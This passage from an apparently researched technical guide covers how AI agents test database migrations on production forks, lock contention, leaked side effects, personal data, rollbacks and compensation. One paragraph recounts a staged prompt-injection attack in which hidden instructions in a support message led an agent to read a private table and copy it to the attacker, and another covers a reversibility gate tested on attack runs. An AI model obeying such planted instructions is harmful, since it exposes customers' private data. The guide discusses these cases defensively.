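Other users can also cause failures that never happen on a fork that has no other users. Suppose a purchase through a referral updates the rows of both the buyer and the friend who recommended the shop. The backfill locks customer 10's row and then needs customer 20's, while a purchase has locked 20's and needs 10's. Neither can continue, which is called a deadlock. PostgreSQL cancels one of them, and that might be the purchase. The fork has no purchases, so the backfill can't deadlock with one there. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*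 (2026) describes real deadlocks that appeared only under production's load. The agent's sandbox also ran an older version than production. According to Gillin, AWS patches Aurora's branches when it updates the production database, so they should avoid this mismatch.

Finally, a fork doesn't reproduce the rest of the production system. If the agent renames a column and updates the website's code to match, the two work together on the fork. But during a real release, servers with the old code may keep running for several minutes and query a column that no longer exists. Tests on a fork also usually leave out the systems of payment and delivery companies.

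### Thirty seconds behind a report

Adding an empty loyalty tier column takes milliseconds on the fork, but during that time PostgreSQL needs an ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock on the customers table, which gives one transaction sole use of it. According to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, no other table lock blocks ordinary reads. By default, a transaction that can't get a lock waits indefinitely.

In production, a manager's sales report is reading the customers table and has 30 seconds left to run. As in the outage that an idle transaction caused, the migration waits behind the report, and new lookups wait behind the migration even though they could run alongside the report. *All your GUCs in a row*, a blog series on PostgreSQL's settings, explains that without this queue, a steady stream of reads could keep a change waiting forever. The website looks up customers 200 times a second, so 30 × 200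 = 6,000 lookups are waiting when the report ends.

If the website has 100 connections to the database, the waiting lookups occupy all of them within half a second. Pages that don't use the customers table then stop loading too, and most of the 6,000 requests wait or time out before they reach PostgreSQL. CERN's *Anatomy of Table Level Locks in PostgreSQL* has a smaller example, in which 30 simple lookups wait behind one change to a table.

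When the report ends, the migration gets its lock, adds the column in a few milliseconds and succeeds. It returns the same result as on the fork, even though the shop has been down for half a minute.

Copying more data wouldn't have given any warning, because the problem depends on who else is using the table. Samokhvalov (2021), in *Zero-downtime Postgres schema migrations need this*, reproduces it with three open sessions and a one-row table.

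A fork can still show which locks a migration takes and how long it holds them, and GitLab planned to report dangerous locks from its clones. Suppose the agent adds the column and fills it in the same transaction, and filling it takes three minutes. In production, 36,000 lookups would arrive while the table was blocked. A test on the fork could measure those three minutes and lead the agent to separate the two steps. It couldn't measure the 30-second wait, because nobody is running the report on the fork.

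### Timeouts, batches and replayed traffic

The usual protection is to limit how long a migration may wait for a lock:

```
SET lock_timeout = '2s';
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN loyalty_tier text;
```

If the lock isn't free within two seconds, PostgreSQL cancels the change and the queue clears. The deployment system then pauses and tries again. With ten-second pauses, the shop's first three attempts would fail and the fourth would succeed, 36 seconds after the start. Each failed attempt would delay about 400 lookups by up to two seconds, which shoppers might barely notice.

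Samokhvalov uses a limit of 50 milliseconds, which would delay only about ten of the shop's lookups per attempt. The pauses between attempts matter as much as the limit, because if the program retried immediately, each new attempt would block the table again, and reads that normally take 0.1 milliseconds could take almost 50. Samokhvalov therefore makes the pauses random and lets them grow longer. In one demonstration, the change succeeded on the twelfth attempt.

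A lock timeout limits how long a migration waits for a lock, not how long it holds one. A change that rewrites the whole table could get its lock immediately and block everyone for an hour. The timeout applies to each lock separately, so a script with five changes might wait almost five times as long as intended. It can also cancel `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY`, which builds an index without blocking updates but spends much of its time waiting for older transactions. Cancelling the command leaves an unusable index that somebody has to remove.

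Running the backfill in small batches helps because a purchase then waits for one batch at most. But until the backfill finishes, some customers have a tier and others don't, so the website has to handle both. Tiers can also go out of date during the backfill. If a customer like Ana crosses a threshold after her batch has run, she keeps the lower tier unless the checkout also updates tiers.

Testing every batch can take too long on a very large table, so GitLab spends 30 minutes running a sample of batches spread evenly across the table. This should find a problem that affects many rows, such as the shop's 300,000 missing spending figures. A single bad row is harder to find. If the sample covers a tenth of the batches, it has a 90% chance of missing the one with that row.

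Traffic replay simulates the users that a fork lacks. A team records production's queries and runs them on the fork, at their original pace, during the migration. This might well reveal the deadlock with referral purchases. But an hour of traffic from a Tuesday afternoon won't include a report that a manager runs on Monday mornings. The replay also becomes less accurate as the fork's data diverges from production's, for instance when a recorded query updates an order that doesn't exist on the fork. The recording also contains personal data, since queries include names and email addresses.

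Some information is available only from production. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* recommends giving agents a read-only tool that shows production's locks, running queries and query plans, instead of a database login. Samokhvalov suggests checking for long transactions first and postponing the change if one has been open for more than a minute. With that tool and that check, the shop's agent might have waited for the report to finish. The migration would still need a lock timeout, because a new report could start just after the check.

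### No published failure rate

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often changes that pass on a fork fail in production. GitLab's 2021 document comes closest, but it describes failures after tests in staging, gives no rate and predates the routine use of clones to test migrations. GitLab's current guide explains the clone test but doesn't compare failures before and after it was introduced. BranchBench can't provide a rate either, because Ang and colleagues assume nobody else is using the database.

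Vendors are more confident than this evidence justifies. Stratton and colleagues list competition for locks among the things a developer can't predict about a migration. They then test the migration on a fork and conclude that the developer can merge it "with confidence". The test justifies more confidence about the data, but not about locks, because the fork has no other users competing for them.

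GitLab is in a good position to measure this because it could compare each migration's result on the clone with its result in production. The shop would learn little from its own record, because even if it promoted 50 changes from forks without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%.

A successful run on a fork is therefore best treated as evidence that the change avoids particular mistakes, such as incompatible rows, a wrong count or a query that reads far too much data. 李 similarly advises keeping the decision to deploy separate from the test result.

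### Emails and charges from a copy

Although a fork has no shoppers, it can still contact them. Starting the shop's website on a fork might send real emails, but the database can also do this by itself, because a fork copies more than rows:

- A trigger is a function that the database runs whenever certain rows change. Most triggers only change other rows, but extensions such as pg_net let them send web requests. If the shop has a trigger that emails customers about a new tier, a backfill on the fork could send up to 2 million emails.
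- Some databases run their own scheduled jobs. The pg_cron extension keeps its schedule in a table, which the fork copies. If the fork's server also loads pg_cron, a nightly job that charges customers for subscriptions might run twice.
- An application may keep its payment provider's key in a settings table. A test version of the website that reads its settings from the fork would then have the live key, and a test purchase could charge a real card.
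- A foreign table looks like part of the database but holds data from another one. Updating it on the fork changes the other database, which may be live.

Queues cause a similar problem. Suppose 300 emails are waiting in a table when somebody makes the fork. If a developer runs the program that sends them against the fork, all 300 will go out twice, once from production and once from the fork, and deleting the fork won't recall them.

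The shop could disable these features when it creates the fork, before the agent gets a login. It would need to stop scheduled jobs, empty the queues and replace live keys with test ones. Turning off every trigger would be a mistake because some affect the migration's result. If a trigger recalculates a customer's discount whenever the tier changes, a migration that changes tiers would leave the wrong discounts on a fork without that trigger.

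Blocking the network is safer because nobody has to find every trigger and key first. abrandl's design runs GitLab's migrations in containers that can't communicate with the outside world. For the shop, the block would also have to cover the fork's own database server, because its triggers and scheduled jobs run there. Code that needs an outside service may then fail unless the team provides an imitation of that service.

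### Real rows and who can read them

A fork is a good test because it copies production's rows, but those rows include people's names, addresses and purchases. Working on a fork stops the agent from changing this data in production, but the agent can still read all of it. If the agent uses a hosted model, whatever it reads also goes to the company that runs the model.

In a staged test in 2025, the security company General Analysis showed how an agent with a database tool could leak data. An attacker hid instructions in a message to customer support. When a developer asked the agent to look through recent messages, it followed those instructions by reading a private table and copying its contents into a reply that the attacker could see.

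A fork would have stopped that particular leak, because the reply would have stayed on the fork, but the agent could still have read the private table. If the agent could also send web requests or post comments on a public project, it could have leaked the same data that way.

A company can also break the law by keeping a test copy too long. In 2018, the Hungarian telecoms company Digi copied the details of about a third of its private customers into a test database after a server fault. It kept the copy for almost 18 months, until an ethical hacker got in. Hungary's data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that a company may copy customers' data to test and fix faults if this is compatible with the original reason for collecting it, but may not keep the copy longer than that work requires. Forks that expire automatically help companies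 meet this limit, though 李 advises checking whether sensitive data remains in the logs after a branch is deleted.

Masking is the usual compromise. AWS told Gillin that it lets agents work with production data without exposing sensitive information. That protection is only as complete as the masking rules, and stricter rules can make the copy less useful. Suppose the shop wants to convert all email addresses to lower case and allow only one account for each. Production has separate accounts for Ana@example.com and ana@example.com, so the migration will fail there. If the masking program replaces them with addresses such as user1@example.com and user2@example.com, the conflict disappears and the migration passes on the masked copy.

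GitLab considered an anonymised copy but abandoned the idea, for several reasons that abrandl lists. Somebody has to review the anonymisation rules every time the schema changes, and one forgotten column could expose people. Even with names removed, the times of a person's actions can identify them when compared with a public profile. Anonymising also changes the distribution of the data and rewrites many rows on disk, so migrations and queries run at different speeds than in production.

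Postgres Conference's *When AI Agents Write Your Code, Who Protects Your Database?* (2026), a talk summary, proposes anonymised clones for agents and claims they can catch migrations that fail on unusual production data, but gives no figures. Whether this works depends on which columns the migration uses. The loyalty tier needs only the spending column, so the shop could mask names and addresses and still find the 300,000 missing figures. The email migration, however, needs the real email addresses.

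Amazon uses empty databases instead of full copies in AWS Amplify, its service for building and hosting web applications. In the version it introduced on 30 November 2026, each branch of the code gets its own PostgreSQL database with the application's tables but no rows, according to GeekRadar's *The new AWS Amplify gives every preview a database* (2026). The list of users also starts empty. Because such a preview contains no customers, an agent can't leak their data from it or email them from its tables.

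However, an empty database is a poor test of a migration. The shop's three updates would all succeed on zero rows, even if their conditions were wrong or missing. A team can load sample data, and two invented customers, one who spent exactly $1,000 and one with no spending figure, would expose two of the agent's mistakes. But someone has to think of those cases, while a full fork already contains them. A test on two rows also shows little about how long a change will take on 2 million, as GeekRadar points out.

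In an older version of Amplify, a team can connect all its previews to one development database, according to AWS's *Fullstack previews*. This saves loading sample data for each preview, but one agent's migration then changes the tables that every other preview is using.

Neon includes production data in its branches by default. According to Neon, Supabase's preview branches normally start without production data, although customers who pay for point-in-time recovery can include it in some branches. So the shop should check what a new branch contains before giving an agent access.

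| What the shop wants to know | Full fork | Masked copy | Empty copy with sample rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do any customers lack a spending figure? | Yes, it would show this | Yes, if masking leaves that column alone | No |
| Do any email addresses clash? | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Roughly how long will the backfill take? | Yes | Yes, less accurately | No |
| Will lookups queue behind a report? | No | No | No |
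| Can the agent read customers' details? | Yes, all of them | Perhaps some | No |

The shop can use both kinds of copy. The agent could write and debug its migration on an empty copy seeded with awkward sample rows. A separate program, without a language model, could then run the finished script on a full fork that the agent can't reach, and send back only row counts, running times and locks. GitLab does something similar. Developers see a summary in the merge request, but only database maintainers and people who request access can open the clone or read the full logs.

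Error messages can also expose personal data to the agent. If a change fails because two accounts have the same email address, PostgreSQL normally includes the address in its error message. The program should therefore give the agent only the type of error and the number of rows affected.

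## What can be undone after promotion?

Discarding a fork is easy because nothing in production depends on it. After promotion, the website reads the new values, customers pay prices based on them, and other programs add data that depends on them. Reversing the change then means removing its effects while keeping what people have done since.

Suppose the loyalty tiers have been live for a year, and support staff have given 3,000 customers gold status by hand, usually as an apology for a lost parcel. The agent writes an update that recalculates every tier from customers' spending. It runs without errors on a fork, a reviewer approves it, and the deployment system runs it on production at 12:00. All 3,000 customers drop to silver or bronze, and the website emails them about their new tier.

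A downgraded customer complains at 12:45. By then the shop has taken another 1,800 orders. Twelve came from downgraded customers, who each paid $5 for delivery that gold members get free. The shop can't recalculate the lost tiers from the spending column, because some customers received gold as an apology.

### Three ways to repair the tiers

The simplest remedy is to rewind the whole database to 11:59. With ordinary point-in-time recovery, as in Aptible's *Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, the host first restores a backup to a new database, which could take an hour or more for 500 GB. Neon's *Instant restore* takes a few seconds, because Neon forks the database from its stored history instead.

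A faster rewind has the same effect on the orders. Neon warns that a restore completely overwrites every database on the branch rather than merging changes. If the shop kept its accounts in a second database on that branch, they would go back to 11:59 too. Google Cloud gives a similar warning about its own restores, and nobody can connect to the server during one.

The tiers would be right again, but 1,800 orders would disappear from the live database, and the shop would still have the customers' money. PostgreSQL's counter for order numbers would also go back, so new orders would reuse numbers that other customers already have in their confirmation emails. Neon keeps the 12:45 state in a backup branch, so somebody could copy back the orders, along with their items, payments, stock changes and any new accounts, but that is a much bigger job than repairing one column for 3,000 customers. Rewinding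 makes more sense when a change has damaged most of the tables and somebody notices before much new data arrives.

The second remedy is to fork the database as it stood at 11:59 and copy back only the damaged values. Databricks, which sells a PostgreSQL service with branches, gives the example of a table that somebody drops at 10:23. The user creates a branch set to 10:22 and extracts the missing data from it. The shop would make one fork from 11:59 and another from just after the update, and load the customer IDs and tiers from each into production as two small tables. Then it would run this:

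```
UPDATE customers AS c
   SET loyalty_tier = b.loyalty_tier
  FROM tiers_before AS b
  JOIN tiers_after AS a ON a.id = b.id
 WHERE c.id = b.id
   AND b.loyalty_tier <> a.loyalty_tier
   AND c.loyalty_tier = a.loyalty_tier;
```

The second condition picks customers whose tier the update changed, and the third skips anyone whose tier has changed again since. The 1,800 orders stay where they are. The agent's update may also have made some correct changes, such as promoting customers who had spent more, so the shop might limit the repair to customers who lost gold.

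The comparison can still miss a later decision. If a colleague reviewed a customer at 12:30 and decided to leave them on bronze, the repair would still change them back to gold, because bronze is also the value the update wrote.

The third remedy is a correcting change, which repairs the current data without using an old copy. This would be enough for a slip such as `>` instead of `>=`. For the 3,000 apologies, the shop would need another record of who received one, such as notes in its support system. If the database's history has expired, a correcting change may be the only option.

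Restoring an old copy, when one exists, is probably safer than asking a model to work out how to reverse a change. *EvoUndo* (2026) compared undo procedures written by a model with saved copies of only the data that an action had affected. When later changes affected other data, the saved copies recovered all 300 tasks and the model's procedures recovered 243. When later changes affected the same data, the saved copies recovered 159 and the model's procedures 131. The tests used data in memory, not a live database, but the results are more credible because they went against the paper's own method.

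Copying values back and writing a correction are both new changes to production. The shop should test them on a fork of the current database and send them through the same gate, even though people will be in a hurry.

### How long the old values last

Rewinding and selective repair both need database history that reaches back to 11:59 and hasn't been deleted. Neon's *Which Postgres providers make it easy to restore a database* lists the most history a project can keep as 6 hours on Neon's free plan, 7 days on the next plan and 30 days on the one above that. But new paid projects keep only one day unless the user raises the setting, which would be too short if the update ran on a Friday and the first complaint came on Monday.

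The shop can avoid depending on this setting by saving the old values as part of the promoted script:

```
CREATE TABLE tiers_before AS
  SELECT id, loyalty_tier FROM customers;
```

For 2 million customers, this table would take up less than 100 MB. The shop could keep it for months and repair the tiers without a fork or a restore.

### What a checkpoint restores by default

A checkpoint is a saved state of an app, and a rollback returns the app to that state. Companies that sell coding agents offer both so that users who dislike the agent's latest work can restore an earlier version. The companies differ in which database a rollback restores along with the code.

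According to Replit's *Data recovery*, a rollback restores the app's files, the development database and the agent's memory to the checkpoint, but never changes production. In an apparently older page, Replit says that a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects it. The confirmation dialog lists what will be restored, so users accustomed to that default can check it before rolling back.

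Production has its own point-in-time restore, with a seven-day window by default. Replit warns that after a restore, users can go back further but not forward again. If the shop ran on Replit and rewound to 11:59, it might be unable to recover the 1,800 orders on its own. Before restoring, it should look up the old tiers in the read-only view of the database's history and write a correction. It should do this before changing the database credentials, because Replit says that history from before such a change may not be viewable.

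By default, Neon's instant restore overwrites the live branch and keeps its previous state as a backup. A snapshot restore normally creates a separate branch and leaves the live one unchanged, according to Neon's *Database versioning with snapshots*. If the user sets `finalize_restore` to true, Neon moves the live connection to the restored copy and adds "(old)" to the previous branch's name.

| Operation | What goes back by default | Newer production data |
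|---|---|---|
| Replit checkpoint rollback | Files, development database and agent's memory | Unaffected |
| Replit production restore | Production database | Lost from the live database |
| Neon instant restore | Every database on the branch | Kept in a backup branch |
| Neon snapshot restore | Nothing, since Neon makes a new branch | Unaffected |

When a user restores a database to an earlier moment, Databricks creates a new branch and leaves the original running, as in the last row. This is the safest default for a busy shop because choosing the wrong restore time doesn't lose any orders.

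Neon recommends the riskier setting to companies that build agents. *Build Checkpoints For Your Agent Using Neon Snapshots* (Landgraf and Soto, 2025) describes a platform that takes a snapshot of production after each change the agent makes. When the user picks an earlier version of the app, the platform restores that version's snapshot over production, so the schema matches the old code.

This works well for an app that has no customers yet. But if the shop restored last week's website this way, it would also restore last week's data, and the live database would lose about 400,000 orders. Neon advises users to delete the "(old)" branch after checking the restore, to save storage, but that branch might hold the only copy of those orders.

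Replit once worked in a similar way. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) describes a rollback that replaced the app's current database with a branch from the time of the checkpoint. Replit now separates development from production, so a rollback no longer puts live orders at risk, but it also can't repair them.

An instant restore doesn't revert Neon's file storage. If the agent had deleted product photos along with the tiers, the restored database would list photos that no longer exist.

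### Schema changes that can be reversed

A team can plan a schema change so that it stays reversible for as long as possible. The usual method, which engineers call expand and contract, is to add the new structure, run it alongside the old one, and remove the old one last. Suppose the shop wants to store tiers as numbers in a new column, `tier_level`, instead of as text in `loyalty_tier`:

1. Add the empty `tier_level` column. To reverse this, drop the column.
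2. Change the website to write every new tier to both columns. To reverse this, go back to the old code.
3. Fill in `tier_level` for existing customers. To reverse this, clear the column.
4. Change the website to read `tier_level` while still writing to both. To reverse this, read from `loyalty_tier` again, which is still up to date.
5. Stop writing to `loyalty_tier`. To reverse this, somebody has to convert every tier set since then back to text.
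6. Drop `loyalty_tier`.

Until step 5, the shop can go back without a backup. After that, the old column gets more out of date with every tier change. If the shop uses its new numbers to add a platinum level, the old code won't be able to handle those customers.

Step 6 removes the old data from the live database. A script that adds `loyalty_tier` again would create an empty column. The shop can refill that column if every number converts exactly to a name, but this won't restore any information that the original conversion dropped. For example, staff might have typed "gold (apology)" for some customers, and converting that to 3 drops the reason they have gold. That detail survives only in backups and the database's history, and can't be recovered once the last of those expires.

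So the shop should wait a long time before step 6, perhaps a month, to cover monthly reports that might still use the old column. Keeping a small text column for a month costs almost nothing. The main burden is that somebody has to release the website several times and remember to finish.

An agent may combine all six steps in one script, because the result looks the same on a fork with no users. The promotion gate could prevent this by rejecting any script that drops a column unless an earlier release has already stopped using that column.

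Whenever the user publishes an app on Replit, Replit applies the agent's schema changes to production, including column deletions. If the agent adds a replacement column and deletes the old one between two releases, production gets both changes at once. Rolling back the development database wouldn't recover the production values from the deleted column.

### Five levels of reversibility

A gate could also consider how hard each action would be to undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five levels and suggest a rule for each. The examples from the shop are added here:

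| Level | Meaning | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act alone | Count the gold customers |
| R1 | Can be restored exactly | Act, then report it | Edit an unpublished product description after saving the old text |
| R2 | A further action makes up for it at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Order stock that the supplier lets the shop cancel for a fixed fee |
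| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Remove a colleague's access to the database |
| R4 | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Never act alone | Send customers' addresses to a stranger |

An action belongs in R1 only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible can write that state back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

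Promotion matters because a change on an isolated fork meets all three conditions, while a promoted change may not. The noon update might meet the first two, if the shop saved the old tiers and has permission to write them back. It failed the third as soon as customers read the email or paid for delivery.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the levels to 536 tools on 20 MCP tool servers. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1 and 115 in R4. The R4 tools are more than half of the 203 that change anything. These counts don't measure how often agents use the tools or cause harm. A tool that runs any SQL command goes into R4, because its worst use determines its level unless a rule recognises a safer one.

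The labels are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI help, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150. For 139 of the 148 tools he rated, he approved batches of ratings an AI had proposed. His final ratings matched the draft for only 75 tools, and he moved 67 of the others to a higher level. He kept one of the 31 R1 labels, which suggests exact restoration is even rarer than the draft implies. The researchers say this review doesn't count as independent agreement.

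They also tested a gate on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, from two benchmarks. Some runs contained hidden instructions from an attacker. The researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 successful attacks. Their gate would have paused all 29 actions for confirmation, while a rule requiring confirmation before every write would have caught 18.

All 11 extra cases came from a separate rule, not from the five levels. That rule treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak if the agent has already read data. When the researchers counted those visits as ordinary reads, the number caught fell back to 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have prompted for approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule. The levels may help a team decide what to save before a change, but this test gives no reason to expect fewer prompts.

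The recovery experiments are the most useful for the shop. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, then made a second edit to represent a colleague's later work. Restoring the original file erased the colleague's edit in all eight cases. A three-way merge removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs, but stopped and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line.

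They found the same problem in SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs. The tool created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the undo procedure dropped the table. The database then matched its original state, but the new row was gone. A test that only compared the database with its earlier state would have counted this as a perfect recovery. After any repair, the shop should therefore check that the wrong tiers are gone and that all 1,800 orders are still there.

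For updates, the researchers saved the old value and restored it only if nobody had changed the row since, as in the shop's repair script. This preserved later changes, whether to the same row or to other rows. They tested each case on only two small examples, and nobody changed the data during the recovery, whereas purchases would continue throughout a recovery of the shop's database.

### Compensation for what the database can't undo

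Correcting the tiers doesn't return the $5 that 12 customers paid for delivery or recall the 3,000 emails. The shop needs to offset effects like these with a new action, which is called compensation.

Database researchers worked this out long before agents existed. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, wanted to avoid transactions that last for hours and hold up everyone else. They proposed splitting a long job into short transactions, each of which commits by itself and has a compensating transaction prepared for it. They called such a job a saga. If T is a step and C is its compensation, the system guarantees one of two sequences:

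```
T1, T2, ..., Tn
T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1
```

Either every step finishes, or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, the system cancels a seat booking by subtracting one from the number of reservations. It can't write back the old number, because other people may have booked in the meantime. The same applies to the shop's stock. If an agent reserves 2 of 10 pairs of shoes and customers then buy 3, cancelling the reservation should leave 7 pairs, not 10.

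The code for a compensating transaction also has to be available when something goes wrong. A database can roll back an ordinary transaction using only its log, but undoing a saga requires the program that performs each compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem therefore discuss storing those programs in the database before running the steps they reverse. The shop could similarly refuse to promote a migration without its repair script.

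Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, considered a case closer to the noon update, in which a transaction commits normally and people later discover that it was a mistake. Other transactions have already used its results, and the aim is to undo the mistake without undoing those transactions. For example, when a customer returns goods, the shop may already have reordered stock and added the customer to a mailing list. Whether to cancel the stock order, and whether to give a refund or store credit, depends on the shop's policy and can't be determined from the database's log.

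A language model could try to work out the compensation when it is needed, but this is risky. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a model to find the inputs for each compensating action, because the model might invent them. The paper promotes a rival system, but the criticism is reasonable, since an agent working from invented inputs could refund the wrong 12 customers and leave two mistakes to fix.

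Restoring a database can't undo payments, messages or disclosures, because the shop doesn't control whoever received them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, makes this point about payments and messages, and recommends linking each outside effect to the record that justified it. If the shop's email log recorded which messages resulted from the noon update, someone could list the 3,000 recipients with one query.

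If the shop keeps its email log in the same database, rewinding to 11:59 also deletes the record of every message it needs to correct. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a system for repairing agents' workflows. Each time the system returns to a checkpoint, it also compensates for outside effects. It adds the compensations as new records and keeps the old records, so people can still see what happened.

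How well compensation works depends on the effect. The shop can refund $5 to each of the 12 customers, which costs $60 and perhaps some fees. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes a settled payment as impossible to undo, but that seems too strict for a shop that can issue its own refunds. That classification fits better when the agent has paid somebody else, who may refuse to return the money. For a sent email, the paper suggests a correction, which would tell the 3,000 customers that they still have gold, but they may already have read the first message.

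Disclosure has no such remedy. Waghmare and Sufi classify the intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can later delete the message. If a promoted change had shown customers' addresses on a public page for 45 minutes, the shop could remove the page and warn people, but anyone who had copied the addresses would still have them.

A rollback can cause an agent to repeat an action outside the system. Replit returns the agent's memory to the checkpoint, so an agent that sent an email after the checkpoint may have no record of sending it and could send it again. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a system that keeps a separate record of irreversible actions to limit such repeats.

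Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model can't remove these consequences once the agent has acted, and that only different tools or a different order of steps can. This follows from how they define their categories, but the practical advice is good. If the shop had held all emails about tier changes for 24 hours after a promotion, all 3,000 messages would still have been unsent when it found the mistake at 12:45, and it could have deleted them from the queue.
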